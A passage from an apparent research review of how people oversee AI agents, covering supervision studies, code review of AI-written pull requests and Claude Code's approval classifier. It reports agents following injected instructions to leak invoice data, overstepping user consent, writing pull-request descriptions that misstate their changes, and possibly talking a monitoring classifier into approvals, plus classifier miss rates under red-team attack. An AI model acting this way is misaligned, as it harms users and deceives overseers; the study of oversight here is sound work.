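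*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People can also be overconfident without a persuasive display. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a hidden defect.

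But some displays help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants checked an AI's solutions to maths problems. They detected 73.5% of errors when the reasoning was plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% when it was shown in one of three interactive displays. Perhaps the Magentic-UI result was different because a reader can often find a mistake in a maths solution by working through it, while someone checking ticket prices may need a page that the agent never opened.

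### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Live supervision gives people a chance to stop an error before it does damage. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with 16 websites, each containing one design meant to manipulate users, such as a consent box ticked in advance, an extra item slipped into the shopping cart or a false deadline.

The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched a recording of Operator at work, shown beside a text version of its plan. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the rest if they objected. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

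Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising, averaged over the 16 designs. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show an improvement in only 10. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and in the remaining two, supervisors did slightly worse.

Operator probably deserves much of the credit. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the best test of what people add:

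| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Even here, supervisors using four of the five designs did better than people working alone. But on average, supervisors still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people, so the differences between designs are very uncertain.

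Participants avoided more manipulation when supervising Operator than when working alone, but they didn't notice more of it. They reported seeing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Supervisors often avoided the manipulation by stopping the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is sensible on a hostile website, but it would also stop some correct work. Tang and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because every website in the study was manipulative.

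Watching also led several participants to overlook alternatives to the product Operator had selected. One accepted its choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the website that they might be too small. Eight participants said they switched between the plan and the browser and often missed actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, for instance assuming it had picked the cheapest product.

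### Preventing problems or correcting them?

A supervisor can do well because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because the supervisor corrects more of them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. Its 48 participants worked with agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved.

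The choice of strategy affected how often problematic actions arose more reliably than it affected how often people corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy was based on a plan, but people's ability to step in once such an action was visible didn't improve as much. Participants' accounts suggest that people needed to recognise when their judgment was called for, as well as have the controls to intervene.

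This study is stronger evidence about live supervision than Tang and colleagues' study, because it used live websites and had more than twice as many participants. It also suggests that some oversight happens before an agent starts a task. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits in advance and planned with their agents, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the results.

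### What can people see when they have to decide?

An overseer who approves an agent's actions one at a time knows when to make each decision, but the reason to refuse may lie several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name doesn't show that it contains the raw rows.

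The researchers had 80 people approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each person saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Missed failures | False alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original rule and the full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
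| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last display had a statement above the approval buttons. In the invoice example, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The reviewer had to decide whether that broke the rule.

Most of the reduction in missed failures came from showing people more information. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last display than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers missed 7 of 30 with each display.

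In this experiment, unlike in the Magentic-UI study, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better with each fuller display. The results may differ because the consequence statement described an effect without judging it, while a green tick marked a requirement as met. The statements were also true, whereas some of the ticks were wrong. In practice, a monitor has to work out the consequence first. Hossain and colleagues found that their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer might see nothing alarming for the rest.

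People approve many improper actions at other permission prompts too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40%, 46% and 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about under three permission systems. The 67% group wrote their own permission rules and saw prompts only for actions those rules hadn't settled, so the higher figure doesn't show that writing rules made them more careless.

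### Time, attention and the chance to undo

No study seems to have tested how well people catch the same errors during a run and after it, so we can't tell from the studies which kind of review catches more. But they suggest what each kind is good for.

Someone reviewing a finished run can work at their own pace, compare distant steps and repeat part of the task. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies typically spent four to nine minutes on an answer. Someone supervising the agent while it works may see the decisive screen for only a few seconds. Tang and colleagues' participants could at least pause the recording, but some still missed actions.

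People watching an agent work may notice things they wouldn't think to check later. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often realised they cared about something, such as the brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent choosing. They also stepped in when an agent was stuck in a loop or ignored a condition such as a price limit.

Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do something else while the agent worked. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a display for this situation with 30 people, who answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. A small window showed the agent's status and changed from green to yellow, orange and red as failed actions accumulated. The agent paused when the window turned red. When users returned to the agent's task, the system replayed what the agent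 had done.

Participants did better on the spreadsheet with this display than with text updates in a chat or a side window, and they did no worse on the arithmetic. But the colours depend on a model that compares screenshots from before and after each action with the intended outcome. This should catch a click that did nothing, although the display might well stay green if the agent successfully entered an estimated ticket price.

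An obvious failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

A late discovery matters less if the error can still be undone. A family that finds the wrong price in the aquarium calculation can ask again before buying anything. In longer tasks, one early error can spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that checking only at the end may then force a complete restart, while confirming every step is tedious. They treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem and aim to minimise the total time.

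That approach works when the only consequence of an error is the time it takes to redo the work. If the agent has already sent the raw invoice rows to the auditor, a careful reviewer can find the mistake the next morning but can't take the file back. Only a check before sending can prevent this, and people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically spent between 16 and 39 seconds on that check.

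## What do reviewers of AI-written code changes need to see?

Much of the best evidence about code review comes from changes that people wrote. Whoever writes a change submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the project's main code. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines added and removed in each file, along with a written description and usually the results of automated tests. When an agent wrote the change, there may also be a session log of the files it read, the commands it ran and the fixes it tried and dropped, but the pull request needn't include this log.

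A diff doesn't show code that the agent should have changed but left alone. Test results cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and the agent often writes the description of its own change.

### Do reviewers miss more in longer diffs?

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 programmers, nearly all professionals, review one small code change and two large ones. People had written the code, and the researchers had planted most of the defects. On average, the programmers found 1.76 of the 3 defects in the small change (59%), but only 35% of the defects in the large changes, which had 9 and 10.

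The drop was especially steep for defects that a reviewer can find only by combining information from several parts of the code, such as a call that passes two values in the wrong order. Reviewers found the one such defect in the small change 76% of the time, but found those in the large changes 35% and 21% of the time.

Size probably isn't the only cause, because the three changes contained different defects and everyone reviewed the small one first. Reviewers were also getting tired. They spent 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, where they found fewer defects. Another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews, so the results come from the more persistent participants.

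Some files in a long diff also have to come last. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, reviewers start with the first file shown. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position matters by asking 106 people to review a change with five short files. The first file contained one defect and the last contained an unrelated one, and the two files were swapped for about half the participants.

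| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule that leaves out one membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" that doubles a shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule was statistically significant. The odds (not the probability) of finding that defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them thought a defect's position hadn't affected whether they found it.

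The effect looks much smaller in project histories. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked which changed files later needed a bug fix. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. Even in first position, more than half the files counted as buggy, so the measure probably reflects how often people edit a file as well as what reviewers missed.

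The same data show that reviewers spread their attention more thinly in larger pull requests. Each extra file was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment, so ten extra files correspond to about 60% lower odds. But the files least likely to need a later fix were in pull requests of around ten files, not in the smallest ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context.

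None of these studies looked specifically at AI-written code. But the limits they found come from the reader's attention, so they probably apply to agents' changes too, and those changes can be larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. Putting the riskiest files first would be an easy precaution, although the evidence for any particular order is weak. Baum and colleagues also tried grouping related parts of a change and couldn't reliably conclude that it helped.

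### What does a passing test show?

A change often includes new tests as well as new production code, the code that does the program's actual work. Some programmers recommend reading the tests first because they show what the change is supposed to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewers who saw the tests first with reviewers who saw the production code first. The 92 programmers did 154 reviews of code written by people, and both groups could switch between the tests and the production code.

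Reviewers who saw the tests first found more bugs in the tests than other reviewers did. They found the same share of bugs in the production code, but fewer maintainability problems there, such as misleading names. Reading the tests first seems to have shifted reviewers' attention without improving the review overall. The order could matter more when an agent wrote the change, because an agent that misunderstands the task may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

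A passing test is evidence that a fix works only if the same test fails without the fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, ran the tests that came with 28 merged fixes on the unfixed code. In 17 cases, the tests passed there too. Some of them may have checked well that the program still gave the right answer, but they couldn't show that it had become faster. Of 30 merged fixes that the study measured directly, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Reviewers of changes like these need to see the program's speed measured before and after the fix.

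### How programmers missed defects that passed the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* shows what people do when the tests pass but the code is wrong. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code had a defect that the automated checks missed. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

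Participants had more than a diff to work with, since they could read the requirements and the code, run the code on their own examples, edit it and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not have revealed this bug. A participant could reveal it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

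The researchers went through the logs to see how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory automated checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check of this kind. The biggest loss came early, when people checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In half the tasks they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, so the paper overstates the problem by concluding that they never did. In five of those tasks, they didn't recognize what the evidence meant.

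Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so their confidence gave little warning of a miss. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a full point more thorough on the task where they caught it. Participants also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

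Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent.

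The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it isn't a general detection rate. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time, but only 8% fixed code that wrongly merged two back-to-back gym classes. The paper reports that participants readily identified the visible failures, but it gives no separate detection rate for them. It also doesn't report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate.

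A passing check may make people less careful. One participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The study shows that people often miss defects after a check passes, but not how many they would have caught without it, because no group saw the same silent defects without a passing check. Comparing passed and failed checks doesn't settle this either, because the failed checks came with a comment that explained the problem.

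### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Experienced maintainers know things about a project that aren't in the diff or the tests, such as its conventions and which other code depends on the changed lines. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference this knowledge makes, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from open-source projects and are graded by automated tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and said whether they would merge them.

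The maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Maintainers can disagree about good code, so not every rejected patch was necessarily faulty. METR therefore mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Measured against that baseline, roughly half the AI patches that passed the tests fell short.

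Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. An overseer who only wants to know whether the code works would accept some of the second group. The maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one of those issues.

The AI models had a single attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, which made the task harder than ordinary work. However, the review was more lenient than usual because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may well do better. Still, the result shows that a test suite and a review by a maintainer who knows the project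 can reveal different problems in the same patch.

### When the description doesn't match the diff

A reviewer who lacks that knowledge may rely on the agent's description of the change, which is sometimes wrong. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. To look for mismatches, they scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task.

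By this score, 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match the code. The true figure is uncertain, because in a hand-labelled sample the score identified only 55% of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were acceptable. It would probably also miss a mismatch between a description of a bug fix and a change that touches the right files but doesn't fix the bug.

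Two of the researchers then read 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. In 45%, the main problem was that the description claimed a change that wasn't in the diff. Another 22% understated what had changed, and 19% contained placeholder or generic text. A reviewer can catch a false claim by looking for the change in the diff. Understatement may be more dangerous, because the description gives the reviewer no reason to look for the unmentioned change.

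Projects accepted 28% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions. Projects accepted only 8 of those 234 pull requests. Among the other four agents, acceptance was about 62% with a mismatch and 82% without. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust. They also advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished work, which a reviewer would reject whatever the description said.

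Other studies had more favourable results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual steps of a change better than people did, while people were better at summarising the whole pull request. But both studies measured textual similarity, which can be high even when a particular claim is false. For example, the description "Handles refunds" would be close in meaning to the gym code, even though that code ignored refunds.

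### Would the session log help?

Reviewers could use the session log to answer some questions that the description and diff leave open. It would show whether an agent that reports passing tests ever ran them, and it would include the many actions that an agent's final report typically leaves out. It could also show that the agent tried a more thorough fix first and gave up on it.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned which reviewers see the agent's log. *Looks Fine to Me* didn't vary access to it, and METR's maintainers worked from the patches. In the studies of human overseers described earlier, a fuller display that included the log helped people catch improper actions, but a sensible-looking process also led people to accept wrong answers. Reading a log also takes time that a reviewer might better spend on the code.

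A useful trial would include some defects that are visible in the diff and others that reviewers can detect only from the log, such as a false claim to have run the tests. Reviewers with and without the log would need the same total time, since those with it might otherwise find more defects only because they worked longer. The trial should also include correct changes with messy logs, because a reviewer who sees an agent fail four times before succeeding may reject a good fix.

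Similar trials could test the other parts of a pull request by showing reviewers the same faulty change with and without a passing test result, or with an accurate or inaccurate description. The studies of mismatched descriptions only observed what projects accepted, so they can't show how many defects a bad description causes reviewers to miss.

### What happens when there is too much to review?

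Better information helps only if reviewers have time to read it. In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer by using AI, and it reached that goal ten months later. By then AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests, and the total number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

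| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers had less time for each change, and nearly a third of changes got no human review. The rise in approvals without comment doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because they may have read those changes carefully.

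Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed code less closely because AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research and development projects, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only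 about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference from other contributors.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Some complained about submissions that came without context or merely repeated a tool's output.

Handing the first review to another AI doesn't clearly reduce the burden of having too much code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that developers who used AI for review were free of this problem, though they may have turned to these tools because they already had too much to review. One developer in the study liked that the AI attached its comments to particular lines, because they could then look at the code and judge for themselves. Such comments at least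 direct a busy reviewer to evidence, as long as the AI has picked the right line.

### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

The share of pull requests at the company that undid, or "reverted", earlier changes fell slightly. We might expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting more bad code through, and He and colleagues take the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is a fair reading, but we can learn little from it about the quality of review.

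A revert happens only if the agent or programmer makes a mistake, the reviewer misses it, somebody notices it later, and that person decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate can stay the same while several of these change at once, as in these invented cases:

| Per 1,000 changes | Faulty | Stopped in review | Merged with a fault | Later reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
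| Weaker review, and people notice fewer faults later | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Weaker review, but better code | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

In both later cases, reviewers catch only 20% of faults instead of 60%, and the number of reverts stays the same. In the first of these, twice as many faults reach the product. In the second, users are no worse off, but only because the code improved.

The company's data can't distinguish these cases. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose faster, so the share that were reverted fell. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues looked for this and found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project within two weeks of merging AI-written code. But they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files, and two weeks is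 too short to catch problems that surface when somebody next has to modify the code. A company would learn more about how well its reviewers are doing by having experienced programmers recheck a random sample of merged changes, with enough time to run the code.

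## What do agent products show the people who approve or review their work?

Someone who gives an agent a task can often see much more of its work than the reviewer of a pull request can. The company that makes the product decides what appears on the screen and what takes an extra click to see.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten showed detailed action logs along with the agent's reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit. The index relied on public information and developers' replies and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some products may show more than their makers had documented.

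Five of the agents had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four had none even though they ran on their own.

The table compares four products. The 2025 entries are old for this field, and current versions may differ.

| Product | Date | Before an action | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (coding), default settings | November 2026 | A second model checks actions such as shell commands; edits inside the project need no approval | Tool results are collapsed, but the user can expand them or interrupt the agent |
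| ChatGPT agent (web tasks) | 2025 | The user approves sensitive steps, such as checkout | The user can watch critical actions, interrupt, or take over the browser |
| Perplexity Comet (web browser) | December 2025 | The agent proceeds without approval once the user has given it a task | The user can't easily step in until the agent finishes |
| HubSpot Breeze (business software) | December 2025 | Actions need approval unless the person setting up the agent decides otherwise | Agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval |

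### What Claude Code shows and what it collapses

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the easiest of these products to examine closely. It was the only agent in the index with public information on all eight safety topics that Staufer and colleagues checked.

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, *Permission modes*, describes several ways to supervise its coding agent. In Manual mode, the user approves most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets the agent edit project files without asking first, and the user can read the diff afterwards. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan, which the user can edit, reject or approve before any changes begin. A user who approves the plan then chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode, where a second model handles most approvals. New terminal sessions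 now normally start in auto mode.

While the agent runs, the display shortens tool results, and the user can click on a result to see it in full. By default, it reduces calls to some outside services to a line such as "Called slack 3 times", according to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Pressing Ctrl+O opens a more detailed record. Anthropic also describes a "focus" view that shows only the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the size of the edits, and the final response.

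The user can keep a panel open beside the conversation to watch the diff grow. Afterwards, they can export the conversation to a text editor or print all of it in searchable form, with every tool result expanded. Auto mode also lists recently blocked actions, which helps users find false alarms. To find harmful actions that the second model allowed, they would have to search the full record.

Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from May in which developers complained that the latest versions of Claude Code no longer displayed its reasoning as it worked. The reasoning may still be available on request. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, an analysis by the makers of a rival coding agent, says Claude Code has a compact default view and a detailed view that includes its thinking, though the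 analysis may cover a different version.

Anthropic has also added a feature that tries to tell users what they missed. A later copy of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, from November 2026, describes a side agent called "You should know", which is off by default. It rereads the conversation from time to time and looks for one thing worth pointing out, such as a trade-off the main agent made without mentioning it. The side agent receives the tool results but can't open files or run commands, so it can flag a suspicious result but not check it.

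### The dispute over file names

Early in 2026, an update to Claude Code started an argument about how much detail its ordinary display should contain. WXLCKNO's *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash* describes how version 2.1.20 replaced file names and search patterns with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Users asked for the details back, or at least a setting to restore them.

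Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News after Anthropic had changed "verbose mode" to bring back the file names and moved the more detailed output behind Ctrl+O. According to Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, Cherny argued that the shorter display would reduce cognitive overload.

Few people want to follow every file read, but one user in the thread explained that seeing the file names had often shown them when to interrupt and give the agent more context. "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent opened the right files or the wrong ones. Users can still see the names, but they have to either suspect a problem and look for them or turn on the fuller display in advance. We can't tell from the complaints how many mistakes users missed as a result.

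Other coding tools have drawn similar complaints. In *Chat now hides code changes. Only shows file*, a user of the code editor Cursor objected that its chat had begun listing the files an agent changed instead of showing the changed code.

### How often do people say no?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company had reported 93% five months earlier. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections probably come from users preferring another approach, but they suggest that people are more willing to object to a plan than to a single command.

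Many people skip some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

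Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because people who keep using the product for 750 sessions differ from those who stop earlier. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors people catch. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

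Users object much more often once they see what the agent has produced. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. A language model classified the messages, and early adopters who share their logs may not be typical users. Still, the low rejection rate at permission prompts doesn't mean users are generally satisfied with what the agent does.

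Users in the same sessions may not have read the code closely. When the agent wrote nearly all of the code in a session, users kept 65% of its lines, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny. The higher figure is hard to explain by better code alone, because an automated security scan found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per committed line in the agent-written code as in the jointly written code.

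### Would people notice a dangerous command?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on code in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Of the 1,053 people asked to approve a command, 143 (13.6%) refused. The model that approves actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model would have allowed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have added very little here.

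The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Hossain and colleagues' reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of improper requests even with the shortest display, probably because they had no other task and saw improper requests far more often. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The testers might have been more careful with their own files, though, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the model refused in its experiment.

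Data from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The two groups may have had different users and tasks, and flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

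### What the approving model is allowed to see

Anthropic calls the model that approves actions a classifier. In this report's terms, it is a judge that decides, before each action it reviews, whether the agent may proceed. Many actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then lets the agent read files and edit the project without asking. Most other actions go to the classifier.

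The classifier sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and a file of instructions for the project. It doesn't see the agent's messages or reasoning, or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives a reason for withholding each:

- The agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that a command is safe because the user has already approved it.
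- Tool results are where hostile instructions usually enter a session, so a classifier that never reads them can't fall for those instructions directly.

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised a particular action, and the agent's opinion on that is poor evidence. METR found that reasoning can help a judge detect an agent's hidden goals, but that is a broader task.

Anthropic varied what the classifier was shown on a set of cases in which agents had overstepped. The classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and contained the agent's own framing. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic doesn't give figures, so we can't tell how large the differences were.

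Without tool results, the classifier can lack information it needs to judge an action. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up. For some decisions, Claude Code therefore collects facts itself and passes them to the classifier. For example, before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any.

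Giving the classifier this kind of context seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples for two weeks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information about the environment. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. New rules about handling data may explain part of the fall. The attacks were also built to find weaknesses, so these rates don't show how often the classifier misses harm in ordinary use.

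When Claude Code controls the Chrome browser, the classifier normally blocks actions that could send page content, cookies or login details to another site, but it allows the agent to visit an address the user named.

### How often is the classifier wrong?

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage examines the same evidence with written reasoning and can overrule it. These are the error rates from March 2026:

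| | False alarms: 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed: 52 real cases of overreach | Missed: 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This trade-off is substantial but may be sensible, because a user who got a false alarm on one action in twelve would probably turn the classifier off.

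The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The test includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it misses overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. More evidence about the command wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because the classifier had misread the user's request.

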